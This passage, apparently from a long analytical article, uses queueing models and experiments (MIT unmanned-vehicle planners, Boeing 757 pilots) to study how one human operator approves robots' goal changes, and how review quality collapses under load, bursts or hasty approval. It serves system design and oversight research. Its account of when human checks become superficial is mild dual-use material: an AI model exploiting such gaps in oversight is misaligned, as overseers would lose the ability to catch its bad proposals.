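A more capable robot needs less steering, so it takes less routine attention from the operator. But it may also detect more anomalies, generate more goals worth pursuing and cover more ground between commands, which gives it more reasons to request approval. Aha's air-combat agent, for instance, changed goals far more often when it ran its full set of checks.

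Suppose an upgrade triples the factory robots' neglect time to 27 minutes. Each robot's routine demand falls from 0.1 to 0.036, and the limit without approvals rises from 10 robots to 28. If each robot still sends six 40-second requests an hour, the limit with approvals rises from six robots to nine. But if the upgraded robots detect more and each send 18 requests an hour, the limit falls to four, two fewer than before the upgrade, even though each robot needs steering less often.

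Approvals also limit how many robots one operator can supervise, however much steering improves. Even if the robots needed no routine attention, six 40-second requests an hour from each robot would limit the operator to 15 robots, or ten at 70% utilisation.

Driverless cars seem to show the opposite trend. Waymo reports that improvements to its software have materially reduced requests per mile. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% in 2026, after its cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Neither company gives totals, so that share could have fallen partly because Motional's other requests grew. Both companies also had reason to emphasise progress, because the senator suspected them of relying too heavily on people. Still, it is plausible that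 cars ask for less help as their driving improves.

Most of these requests are about how to get past an obstacle, which changes only the route. A car that has learned to drive round a parked lorry no longer needs to ask about it. But a rule requires a robot to ask before changing its goal, however well it can carry out the new one, so better driving doesn't reduce those requests. With better judgment, a robot might propose fewer bad goal changes but more good ones, so the number of requests could fall or rise.

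An approval rule also prevents operators from saving attention by waiting for robots to solve their own problems, which works well when robots are asking for help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, expert operators waited before intervening, which gave robots time to recover by themselves and made the team more efficient. In one of the study's four scenarios, the robot did better alone than with human help. Waymo's cars may ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers. A robot that needs approval cannot resolve its own request, so waiting only prolongs the delay. A robotaxi fleet's request rate could therefore overstate or understate the load on an operator who has to answer every request.

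### What an average load leaves out

Robots can be left waiting for help even when the team needs well under all of the operator's time. *Reverse to Advance* estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% of one operator's time, for disks, and 30.8%, for test tubes. The estimate covers four tasks in which an operator had to restore the scene whenever a robot arm failed to reset it. These figures are averages, so they don't give a maximum waiting time. The paper suggests staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that needs help, but it doesn't measure whether this would reduce the waits.

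The estimate also uses an optimistic length for each interruption. The disk robot failed to reset the scene in a fifth of its cycles but needed only 21 seconds of help in its whole run, so each recovery took a few seconds. That seems possible only if someone was already standing by. An operator with ten robots would first have to notice the alert and reach the robot that sent it.

None of these robots needed approval for its goals. If each robot also sent six approval requests an hour, and each request took the operator 40 seconds, ten robots would add 67 percentage points to the operator's load, raising it to about 75% for disks and 97% for test tubes. Both loads would exceed the 70% planning limit, even though robot failures would account for less than a third of the operator's work in each case.

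Requests may also be most frequent when the operator is busiest. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), Siwek and Świetlicka used 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital to simulate delivery robots that need people to load, unload and clean them. Without robots, the hospital's transporters spent only about a fifth of their time on deliveries. Yet when software chose between robots and people to minimise delays, 46% of robot missions began when no transporter was idle, compared with 18% when it assigned missions to robots at random. This is probably because the software used robots mainly when people were too busy to carry the items themselves, and so too busy to help a robot.

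An operator can avoid some clashes between requests because they are predictable. Nickerson and Skiena consider vehicles that need a remote driver at every traffic circle, and calculate how far apart to space the vehicles so that no two enter a circle at once. This works because the circles' locations are known in advance. But nobody knows beforehand where a search robot will find heat behind a wall, and a single aftershock could prompt all six factory robots to ask for new goals within the same minute.

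## When the approval queue stops keeping up

If ten robots each send six requests an hour and each request takes 40 seconds to review, the reviews take up two-thirds of an operator's time. How long each robot waits for an answer also depends on how unevenly the requests arrive, how much the reviews vary in length, and what the robots do while they wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives estimates of the wait.

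To keep the calculations simple, suppose the operator has no routine interactions and does nothing but answer requests. The first calculations also assume that:

- one operator answers requests in the order they arrive and never takes a break
- reviews average 40 seconds but vary at random, following an exponential distribution (most are short, and a few take several times the average)
- the robots send requests at random times, independently of one another

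The last assumption is reasonable for a large team whose robots work mostly independently. A standard theorem shows that requests from many independent sources arrive almost at random, even if each source is fairly regular. The assumption fails badly when one event affects all the robots.

### Robots that keep working while they wait

A robot that maps nearby rooms while it waits for an answer can go on finding things to ask about, so a backlog does nothing to slow the arrival of new requests. Utilisation is then ρ = *N·a·s*, where *N* is the number of robots, and the mean time from sending a request to getting an answer is:

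mean time to an answer = *s*/(1 − ρ)

A robot that makes six requests an hour takes up one-fifteenth of the operator's time. With 10 such robots, the mean time to an answer is 120 seconds. It rises to 200 seconds with 12 robots and 600 seconds with 14, so the last two robots add five times as much delay as the two before them.

With 15 robots, the operator would have to be busy all the time. They could just keep up if a request arrived exactly every 40 seconds and each review took exactly 40 seconds. But when requests arrive at random, the operator sometimes has nothing to review and can't make up that time later, so the average backlog keeps growing. With 20 robots, 120 requests arrive each hour and the operator answers 90. After an hour, about 30 are waiting, and a new request will wait 20 minutes for its review to start.

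These are averages, and in this model the time to an answer is exponentially distributed. The share of requests that take more than 10 minutes to get an answer rises from one in 20 with 12 robots to more than one in three with 14.

A short trial could easily miss the problem, because a queue near its limit takes a long time to build up. It settles in roughly *s*/(1 − √ρ)², which is 20 minutes for 10 robots but nearly 10 hours for 14. A designer who tested 14 robots for half an hour, starting with no requests waiting, would probably see much shorter waits than an operator would face at the end of a shift.

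The formula also becomes less realistic near the limit. With 14 robots, an average of one request per robot is outstanding, and some robots have several. If the operator approves a robot's first request, its second may no longer make sense.

Waits also depend on how much the reviews vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who review the output of AI systems, and their central result uses the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which holds for any distribution of review times:

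mean wait before the review starts = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *s*

Here *c* is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. For exponential reviews *c* is 1, and adding the mean review time to the mean wait gives *s*/(1 − ρ) again. With 12 robots, the mean time to an answer falls from 200 to 120 seconds if every review takes exactly 40 seconds. It rises to 300 seconds if nine reviews in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes 220, even though the mean review time is still 40 seconds. A designer who records only the mean review time therefore can't predict the waits. Bursts of requests lengthen waits in a similar way.

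For some decisions, any wait is too long. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) uses a queue model with random arrivals and exponential service times to calculate how many supervisors a fleet needs while its vehicles merge into traffic. It sets a reliability target, such as 99% or 99.99%, instead of an acceptable average wait. A single operator would fall well short of such a target with three robots, because a request finds the operator free with probability 1 − ρ, and one request in five has to wait.

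### Robots that stop until they get an answer

A robot that sends a blocking request can't send another until the operator answers, so the queue can never be longer than the number of robots. But the robots stand idle while they wait.

Industrial engineers studied this problem long before anyone supervised robots. In the machine-repair model, which Conny Palm and H. Ashcroft were among the first to analyse, one worker looks after several automatic machines that stop at random. Engineers also call this the machine interference problem because the machines interfere with each other's service, as *A survey of the machine interference problem* (2007) explains. A robot waiting for approval corresponds to a stopped machine in this model.

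Sztrik (2004), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, gives a convenient way to calculate the operator's utilisation *U* by adding one machine at a time. Let NT be the average working time between requests, here 10 minutes, and let *r* = *s*/NT. Then:

*U*₁ = *r*/(1 + *r*)

*U*ₙ = *n·r*/(*n·r* + 1 − *U*ₙ₋₁)

The operator answers *U*/*s* requests per second. Each robot sends one request per cycle of working and waiting, so *N* robots send *N*/(NT + *T*) requests per second, where *T* is the mean wait for an answer. The two rates must be equal, so *T* = *N·s*/*U* − NT. The average number of robots at work is *U*·NT/*s*.

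| Robots | Time to an answer if robots keep working and asking | Time to an answer if robots stop | Average number working if robots stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 s | 78 s | 8.8 |
| 12 | 200 s | 95 s | 10.4 |
| 14 | 600 s | 118 s | 11.7 |
| 16 | grows without limit | 148 s | 12.8 |
| 20 | grows without limit | 238 s | 14.3 |
| 30 | grows without limit | 600 s | 15.0 |

Answers come sooner when robots stop to wait for them, but only because stopped robots send no new requests. Response time alone therefore makes the system look better than it is. With 14 blocking robots, each answer takes about two minutes, but more than two robots are idle at any moment.

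With 30 robots, the operator is almost never free and needs 30 × 40 seconds, or 20 minutes, to attend to every robot once. Each robot works for 10 of those minutes and waits for the other 10. On average 15 robots are working, and adding more robots cannot raise that number. Increasing the team from 16 robots to 30 adds only about two working robots on average.

Sztrik calls the point where the team begins to outgrow the operator the saturation number:

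*N** = 1 + NT/*s* = 1 + 600/40 = 16

This is the fan-out equation with review time in place of interaction time, and it assumes the same perfect timing. With random times, 16 robots already wait about two and a half minutes for each answer, nearly four times as long as the review takes. Olsen and Wood's version counts only working robots and gives 15, the maximum number working in the table.

Sztrik shows that the model's results hold for any distribution of working times with the same average, as long as the review times are exponential. The results for 30 robots depend even less on either distribution, because the operator is busy nearly all the time regardless.

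Whether 16 robots is too many or too few depends on whether the operator's time or the robots' time is scarcer. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a system in which one person provides demonstrations for a fleet of robot arms that carry out the rest of each task themselves. Its formula for fleet size is also one more than a ratio of rates, but it gives the minimum number of robots needed to keep the person busy.

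Many real robots would fall between the two cases. A robot might keep mapping while it waits but be allowed only one outstanding request. It would stay useful and the backlog would still have a limit, but the robot would have to discard anything it found in the meantime or save it for the next request.

### Robots that all ask at once

Suppose 30 robots each send an average of one request an hour. Reviewing them takes a third of the operator's time, well below the 70% planning limit. If the requests are independent, the mean time to an answer is 60 seconds.

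Now suppose the requests all have the same cause, such as an aftershock that comes about once an hour and blocks every robot's assigned area. The operator still spends a third of each hour on reviews, but the 30 requests arrive together. The robots wait more than 10 minutes on average for an answer, and the last one waits 20. The operator then has nothing to do for the other 40 minutes. The robotaxi backlog in San Francisco in December 2025 also began with a shared cause.

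Recovery takes longer if ordinary requests keep arriving. A backlog of *n* requests then takes an average of *n·s*/(1 − ρ) to clear, where ρ is the fraction of the operator's time that ordinary requests alone take up. The 20 minutes become 30 if that fraction is a third, and an hour if it is two-thirds.

The arithmetic assumes that the operator reviews each request separately. If all 30 robots have detected the same fire, one decision might settle every request. But after an aftershock, each robot may face a different obstacle, and the best goal for one depends on where the others go. The reviews could then take longer than usual.

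To allow for such surges, a designer has to ask which events would make many robots send requests together, and then count the robots.

### Operators who slow down under load

So far the average review has taken 40 seconds however busy the operator is. When the operator is near capacity, a small change in review time has a large effect on the queue. The queue grows without limit once reviews average 50 seconds with 12 robots, or 43 seconds with 14.

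Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, built a model in which the time per task depends on how busy the operator has recently been. They based it on the Yerkes–Dodson law from psychology, which holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. The operator's state *x* runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (continuously busy) and changes according to:

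d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *x*)/τ

Here *b* is 1 while the operator is working and 0 otherwise, and τ sets how quickly the effect of past work fades. A task takes time *S*(*x*), evaluated when the task begins.

In *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, Savla and Frazzoli illustrate the model with a curve from one of their earlier experiments, *S*(*x*) = 229*x*² − 267*x* + 99 seconds. A fully rested operator (*x* = 0) takes 99 seconds to complete a task. The time falls to about 21 seconds at *x* = 0.58, then rises to 61 seconds for an operator who has been busy without a break (*x* = 1).

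They proved that there is a highest arrival rate the operator can sustain under any schedule. Holding tasks back whenever *x* is above a certain threshold achieves this rate. The proof requires *S*(*x*) to be convex (curving upwards) and to rise steeply enough at high workloads. Under those conditions, an operator who rests at the right times completes more tasks than one who never stops.

On the experimental curve, if *x* changes very slowly, an operator can complete at most about 105 tasks an hour, and is busy 66% of the time at that rate. An operator who never rested would complete 59. At six requests per robot per hour, the first operator could supervise 17 robots and the second nine.

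The model also has a tipping point. Suppose 90 tasks arrive each hour and the operator starts each one as soon as possible. If *x* again changes slowly, the operator's busy time settles at 54%. But if a bad spell pushes *x* above about 0.8, tasks begin to take too long, the backlog keeps the operator busy, and tasks take longer still. The operator never catches up, even though requests arrive no faster than before. Savla and Frazzoli's rule prevents this by making the operator rest while the queue is growing, which a supervisor in an emergency would probably find hard to accept.

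Savla and Frazzoli's results are mathematically sound, but they apply to real operators only as far as the curve does. They call the experimental justification loose, and *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (Frazzoli and Savla, 2012) offers only preliminary evidence that the approach suits human operators. The best workload of 66% is close to the 70% planning limit, but one curve from one kind of task is weak support for a general rule. The original proof also assumes that tasks arrive at regular intervals, although Savla and Frazzoli say the results extend to random ones.

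Later theorists have changed the model. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes schedules that keep the queue stable while minimising the share of time the operator spends working. In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022), the operator also chooses how thoroughly to do each task.

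There is better evidence that busy operators are slow to turn to the next vehicle. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), 74 people supervised simulated vehicles of different types. The busier the operators were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention, a delay the queueing formulas leave out. Adding this relationship to a simulation made it reproduce the data more accurately and better predict results for other mixes of vehicles.

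Work can speed up, slow down or do both as load increases, according to a review of studies of toll booths, hospitals, call centres and factories (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018). Drivers in a long line at a toll booth were more likely to have their change ready, so payment took less time. Hospital workers sped up at first but slowed down after a long period of overwork. In another hospital study, patients' stays became longer as the wards filled, then shorter as doctors discharged people early, then longer again above 93% occupancy. *Load Effect on Service Times*, as the review is titled, concludes that no single response is typical and that researchers should look for the particular cause in each setting.

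Several of these causes could affect an approval queue at once. Fatigue would lengthen the reviews, while pressure might shorten them. But an operator who keeps up by reading requests less carefully isn't really supervising more robots.

### Whether to answer every request

An operator who can't give every request enough time must either review them all hastily or leave some unanswered. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) proved that leaving some unanswered is better under certain assumptions.

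They assume that the probability of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve, *f*(*t*), where *t* is the time the operator spends on the task. The probability stays low at first, then rises quickly and levels off. Each correct decision earns one point. With a fixed time *T* for a batch of identical tasks, the best plan is to choose the number *m* that maximises *m·f*(*T/m*), divide the time equally among *m* tasks, and skip the rest.

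Suppose 20 requests arrive together, the operator has 10 minutes, and a review lasting *t* seconds leads to the correct decision with probability *f*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*t* − 30)/5)). A 30-second review is then right half the time, and a 40-second review 88% of the time. Reviewing all 20 requests for 30 seconds each gives 10 correct decisions on average, while reviewing only 15 for 40 seconds each gives about 13.

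Srivastava and colleagues also considered tasks that lose value while they wait. As the penalty for delay rises, the best review time shortens gradually to a critical length and then drops straight to zero, because a shorter review would not make a correct decision likely enough to justify the time.

The result depends on the S-shape. If accuracy rose quickly from the first second and then levelled off, the best plan would be to give every request in the batch the same short review. Psychological models of simple two-way choices support the S-shape, but decisions about goals may differ, since the operator could reject an obviously bad proposal at a glance.

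The model also scores a wrong decision the same as no decision. For approvals, a wrong yes may be much worse than no answer, which strengthens the case for skipping some requests. But skipping a blocking request leaves the robot stopped, so it needs a default, such as returning to its old goal after a set time.

Operators may skip requests even if the designer hasn't planned for it. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) models a person who manages several drones and is sometimes asked to log the position of a moving target. Based on earlier research, the model assumes that each request adds to the operator's workload and makes them more likely to ignore the next one. Under that assumption, a system that asks less often could get more of its important questions answered.

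### Proposals that go stale

A proposed goal may be valid only briefly. By the time the operator answers, the survivor's heat signature may have faded, another robot may have reached the room, or the robot may no longer have enough charge to get there. *Calculation of the steady state waiting time distribution* (Gurevich, Hadad and Keren, 2016) extends the machine-repair model to services that must happen within a time limit. Missing the limit on an approval request can also create more work, because the robot may update its proposal and ask again.

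Suppose each proposal expires after 5 minutes, the operator finds out that it has expired only after reviewing it in full, and the robot then sends a new version. Robots keep working and making requests while they wait. At an average of 40 seconds per review, once about eight requests are outstanding, the last will be answered after 8 × 40 = 320 seconds on average, which is too late. The robot then sends a new request, which joins the back of the queue. From then on the operator is fully occupied, but most reviews only lead to another request. The backlog grows even though the original requests would take up only part of the operator's time.

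Chance alone can start this. If the queue starts empty and requests arrive at random, a team of 12 robots reaches eight outstanding requests after 56 minutes on average. A team of 10 takes a little over two hours, and a team of six takes about 47 hours. Counting repeat requests would shorten these times. If proposals never expired, the limit would be 15 robots, and the teams of 10 and 12 would recover by themselves. With a 5-minute expiry, an operator supervising 10 robots could expect to lose control of them during a single shift, so six or seven would be a more sensible limit.

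This result is calculated from assumed numbers, and no experiment has tested it with approval requests. It depends most on the assumption that the operator reviews expired proposals. If software deleted those proposals before the operator saw them, the operator would spend time only on live requests, though some robots would never get an answer in time.

Duplicate requests cause a similar problem. If a robot resends a request without withdrawing the first copy, the operator may have to open both. With 12 robots, 22% of requests take longer than 5 minutes, and robots that resent after 5 minutes would duplicate all of these. Retries don't add work in some of Sztrik's examples, such as disk drives that share a controller, because a device that finds the controller busy tries again later and the failed attempt takes up none of the controller's time.

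Approving a goal can also lead to further requests. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy simulation in which the operator assigns a surface vessel to investigate an unknown contact, then identifies the contact from an image when the vessel arrives. If the contact is an enemy, the operator assigns an underwater vehicle to attack and must act again once it is in position. One contact can therefore need the operator's attention three times. If a fifth of all approval reviews led to another 40-second request, each original request would take an average of 50 seconds of the operator's time, and the limit would fall from 15 robots to 12.

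In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an error that the reviewer misses may return later as repair work for the same people. The average time per task is therefore the review time plus the probability of a missed error multiplied by the average repair time. Suppose 5% of the operator's 40-second decisions are mistakes, and each mistake takes 10 minutes to fix. Each request then takes an average of 70 seconds, and the limit falls to eight robots. If the operator halves the review time to try to catch up and mistakes rise to 15%, each request takes an average of 110 seconds and the limit falls to five.

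Bartolucci and Vivo also derived how an ideal reviewer would respond to congestion. Time spent on one task delays all the others, so the reviewer checks only the riskier tasks and spends less time on each. In their model, this policy best balances delay against errors, but it means that scrutiny is weakest when the queue is longest. An operator who followed it would approve more of the robots' goal changes without examining them.

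## Experiments on how operators handle requests for approval

The ideal reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model examines each task less closely as the queue grows. Real operators might do the same, or they might ignore requests altogether. The experiments closest to this situation were done at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where planning software kept offering an operator new task plans for a team of unmanned vehicles.

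### A planner that keeps offering new plans

The MIT experiments used a simulator called OPS-USERS, in which one person commanded a mixed team of vehicles that had to find hidden targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes how the operator and the software shared the work. The operator chose the team's tasks, and the vehicles divided them among themselves by auction, with each task going to the highest bidder. The operator also identified targets from camera images, approved every weapon launch and answered chat messages from a command centre.

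Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied how often the planner should offer a new schedule, which it could draw up within seconds. They set the interval between prompts at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When the planner had a schedule that it scored higher than the current one, a button turned green and an alert sounded. The operator could then compare the two and accept, reject or try to modify the new one. Operators could also request a new schedule at any time.

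A prompt every 30 seconds makes 120 an hour, the same number that 20 factory robots would send if each sent six requests an hour. At that rate per robot, a prompt every 45 seconds corresponds to about 13 robots, and a prompt every 120 seconds to five.

Faster prompting increased the operators' workload and worsened the whole team's results. About 35% of participants reported frustration with the planner, according to Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*.

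At least a third of the operators ignored the timing of the prompts. They performed significantly worse than those who followed the prompts, and they had a higher workload. Instead of replanning when prompted, they called up new schedules in rapid succession at times they chose themselves. Operators who played video games were more likely to follow the prompts and performed better, while those with a negative attitude towards drones tended to perform worse.

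The researchers did not assign people to follow or ignore the prompts, so that choice may not have caused the difference in scores. Confusion about the simulator might have led someone both to distrust the planner and to score badly. The finding about faster prompting is stronger because the researchers set the rate themselves.

### When operators set the rate

In the follow-up experiment, operators could use a dial to set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds. They could also turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people took part, about a third of them with military experience. Sixteen had been in an earlier experiment with the simulator, and the other 13 had half an hour's practice beforehand. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, which started with the dial at 30, 45 and 120 seconds in varying order.

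Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. The table shows the intervals they chose. The interval in force is each operator's average over the session, excluding the ten sessions in which someone turned the prompts off.

| Starting interval | Operators who never moved the dial | Interval in force (mean) | Interval in force (median) | Interval at the end (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 12 of 29 | 65 s | 30 s | 30 s |
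| 45 s | 13 of 29 | 70 s | 45 s | 45 s |
| 120 s | 8 of 29 | 102 s | 93 s | 69 s |

On average, people lengthened the two short intervals and shortened the long one, but stayed fairly close to where they started. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect. Some of it needs no psychological explanation, because anyone who never changes the setting keeps the starting interval, and the average also counts the time before an operator's first change. The interval at the end of the session better reflects what people wanted. The starting interval still affected it, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.041, compared with p < 0.001 for the average).

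The starting interval had no significant effect on how often operators opened the comparison screen (p = 0.466). This helps to explain why Maere, Clare and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an earlier paper on adjustable prompts, concluded that operators favoured particular intervals wherever they started. Operators seem to have had their own pace for looking at plans, even when they left the dial near its first setting. The interval they set was only loosely correlated with how often they replanned (0.325), although the 2012 paper describes the two as closely aligned.

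The operators' busy time and self-rated workload did not differ between starting intervals. In the first experiment, where the rate was fixed, faster prompts had raised workload. The researchers therefore concluded that the dial let people keep their workload under control.

Performance still depended on the starting interval. Teams that started with a 30-second interval found the fewest targets and spent the least time tracking them, while teams that started with a 45-second interval destroyed the most hostile targets. The area searched did not differ significantly between starting intervals.

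It isn't clear how the starting interval could have caused this if operators looked at plans equally often and were equally busy. The average interval in effect did not predict performance either. The alerts may have distracted people even when they ignored them, or a hectic first few minutes may have put them behind. The three sessions also used different scenarios, which the researchers considered similar in difficulty. If each scenario always came with the same starting interval, a difference between scenarios would look like an effect of the prompts.

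Maere and colleagues also found that when operators replanned more often, the team destroyed more targets but tracked the others less well. The best rate of prompting therefore depends on whether destroying or tracking targets matters more.

Letting operators control how often they receive approval requests would be harder. An operator in the simulator could safely reduce the frequency of prompts because the vehicles carried on with the last plan. If the factory operator limited the robots to one request every two minutes, the robots would have to delay or drop some proposals. One participant finished all three simulator sessions with the prompts off, but turning off requests in the factory would mean that nobody investigated the heat behind the wall.

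### How far a new plan resembles a goal change

The operator in these experiments approved a list of tasks for the whole team. Accepting a new plan that adds a target to track or drops an area from the search is a goal change, because it changes what the team is trying to achieve. A plan that puts the same tasks in a different order is closer to a route change. The experiments counted both as replanning. Vehicles could also swap tasks among themselves without asking anyone, if the swap didn't affect the quality of the overall plan.

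The prompts differed from blocking requests because no vehicle stopped to wait for an answer. An operator who ignored a prompt lost only the improvement that the new plan offered. Prompts could not pile up, because an unanswered one left a single button lit. A larger team would not necessarily have produced more prompts, because one planner served all the vehicles. The experiments therefore show how frequent prompts affect an operator's attention, but not what happens when robots stand idle. Blocking requests that arrived at the same rate would probably do more damage.

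One comparison might also take longer than one review in the factory. The MIT operators had to judge a schedule for the whole team, while the factory operator starts from one robot's proposal and checks how it affects the others.

Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance improved the same kind of planner's performance by up to 50%, but people added little on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. These results support having the operator decide which tasks are worth doing while software assigns a vehicle to each.

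### A model of trust and workload

The same research group tried to explain why some operators work well with a planner and others don't. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) built a computer model in which levels of trust and workload rise and fall during a mission. The model uses system dynamics, a method designed for situations where effects feed back on their causes.

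In the model, the operator notices how well the team is doing after some delay and compares this with what he or she expected. The difference changes the operator's trust in the planner. Trust affects how often the operator intervenes, and interventions change the operator's workload and the team's performance, which the operator then notices.

Suppose a factory robot proposes three goals in a row that turn out to be warm pipes. The operator trusts it less and starts checking every proposal against the raw thermal image, so reviews take longer and the queue grows. If the robot's next proposals are good, the operator may take a while to notice and will keep checking just as thoroughly until then. The queue formulas don't include this effect because review time in them doesn't depend on the robots' record.

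Clare first checked the model against three sets of experimental data and had to customise it for one of them. Reproducing existing data is a fairly easy test, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit many different results. For a harder test, Clare used the model to predict the effect of changing people's initial trust in the planner, then ran a new experiment to check the prediction.

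The model's predictions were accurate. People who often played video games tended to trust the planner too much. The system performed 10% better with gamers primed to start with less trust than with gamers primed to start with more. Both groups were primed, so this difference doesn't measure the improvement over gamers who weren't primed. The result also applies only to gamers.

In the 2010 experiment, gamers did better because they followed the planner's prompts, but they later did better with less trust in it. Both results can hold if a moderate level of trust works best. People who ignored the planner lost its help, while those who trusted it too much presumably failed to correct its mistakes. A designer who aims only to make operators answer more requests could lead them to trust the planner too much.

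### Consent compared with exception

The MIT experiments used management by consent, in which new plans took effect only if the operator accepted them. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared this approach with management by exception and with manual control. Their participants supervised simulated remotely operated vehicles that had to find targets, and used software whose advice varied in accuracy. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

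In the MAUVE experiment, by contrast, management by exception did best on several measures, perhaps partly by chance because few people used each level of support. The better method could also depend on how often the software is wrong and how much harm a mistake does.

As a rough calculation, suppose 12 factory robots each send six requests an hour, the operator has no other work, and reviews average 40 seconds. Suppose also that one proposal in ten is bad and that a finished review always catches it. Under consent, if robots stop work until the operator answers, each robot stands idle for about 95 seconds per request. Under exception, the robots keep working and carry out their proposals after 60 seconds unless the operator objects. If the operator reviews the proposals in order, about 74% will take effect before the operator finishes reviewing them.

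If a bad goal change wastes 10 minutes of a robot's time, the robot loses an average of 0.1 × 0.74 × 600 = 44 seconds per proposal under exception, less than half of what it loses under consent. If a bad change wastes 30 minutes, the average loss under exception is 133 seconds, and consent is better. The two are equal at about 21 minutes. Where a bad goal change could kill someone, robot time is the wrong measure, and the case for consent is much stronger.

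By the same calculation, management by exception provides little review in a busy team. Even with six robots, when the operator is busy only 40% of the time, about 41% of proposals would take effect before the operator finished reviewing them.

Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, expected the best number of drones per operator to vary with the level of automation. At several operator-to-drone ratios, they compared management by consent, defined as the operator selecting the task, with management by exception, defined as the computer selecting it. Selecting a task takes more work than answering yes or no to a robot's proposal, so their comparison doesn't transfer directly to approval requests.

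A fleet could also use one method for goals and another for routes, as an approval rule usually would. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* also describes an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues in which operators supervised software that assigned sensor tasks to drones and software that planned the drones' routes. Operators performed better on both jobs when the two had the same level of automation. When the levels differed, operators were more likely to lose track of what the software would do by itself. Assigning tasks and planning routes are close to the two layers that an approval rule separates, so using different methods for those layers may worsen performance, and operators may sometimes forget which changes are waiting for them.

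Management by exception also leaves the operator to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposal to give aircraft more control over their own flight paths and have air traffic controllers manage only the exceptions. They describe a dilemma in which a controller who intervenes early uses much of the attention the arrangement was supposed to save, while one who waits for clear evidence of a problem may have too little time to solve it.

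Despite these drawbacks, management by exception is common in practice. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) reports that operators of mature robot fleets either watch camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts about exceptions. Most experience with real fleets is therefore weak evidence of how well people would cope with approving every goal change.

### Whether people still check

Consent protects against bad proposals only if the operator notices what is wrong with them. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757. Each flew eight simulated descents and responded to instructions from air traffic control (clearances). Every descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot object or intervene.

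In an earlier paper, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, describe the types of conflict:

- Goal conflicts: the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a rule or clash with another constraint on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.
- Implementation conflicts: the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does it in an undesirable way.

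Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so allowed the automation to go ahead. They did worse under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

The way pilots monitor automation helps to explain this. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, notes that they tend to look at the instruments that ought to change and confirm that they do. Pilots can catch automation doing too little this way, because the expected change is missing, but not automation doing something extra, because they have no reason to look for it. For example, when a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach, and pilots often miss the deletion.

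A factory operator could make the same mistake. Suppose the operator lets the robot in sector four investigate the heat, and the software also removes the robot's remaining rooms from the search list. The operator sees the robot drive to the wall, as expected, and doesn't discover until much later that nobody has searched the rooms. The approved goal was reasonable, so studying the request more carefully would have helped only if the request mentioned the rooms.

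The pilots also sometimes missed impossible goals, which should be easier to spot. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which an automated system loaded clearances straight into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some wasted time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Automatic loading saved some typing, but typing in an altitude probably makes a person think about it. One-click approval of a robot's goal could have the same drawback.

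Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. The first result makes sense because people check less carefully when they trust the sender. The second is more surprising, but pilots who distrusted the automation may have used it less and had a poorer idea of what it would do.

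The pilots were trained professionals with one aircraft each, and every descent contained a conflict. Robot operators might have less training, several robots to keep track of and long runs of harmless proposals between the bad ones, all of which would probably make detection worse. But the pilots' display gave poor feedback about what the automation was doing, and a better one might have helped.

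### How hasty reviews hide an overload

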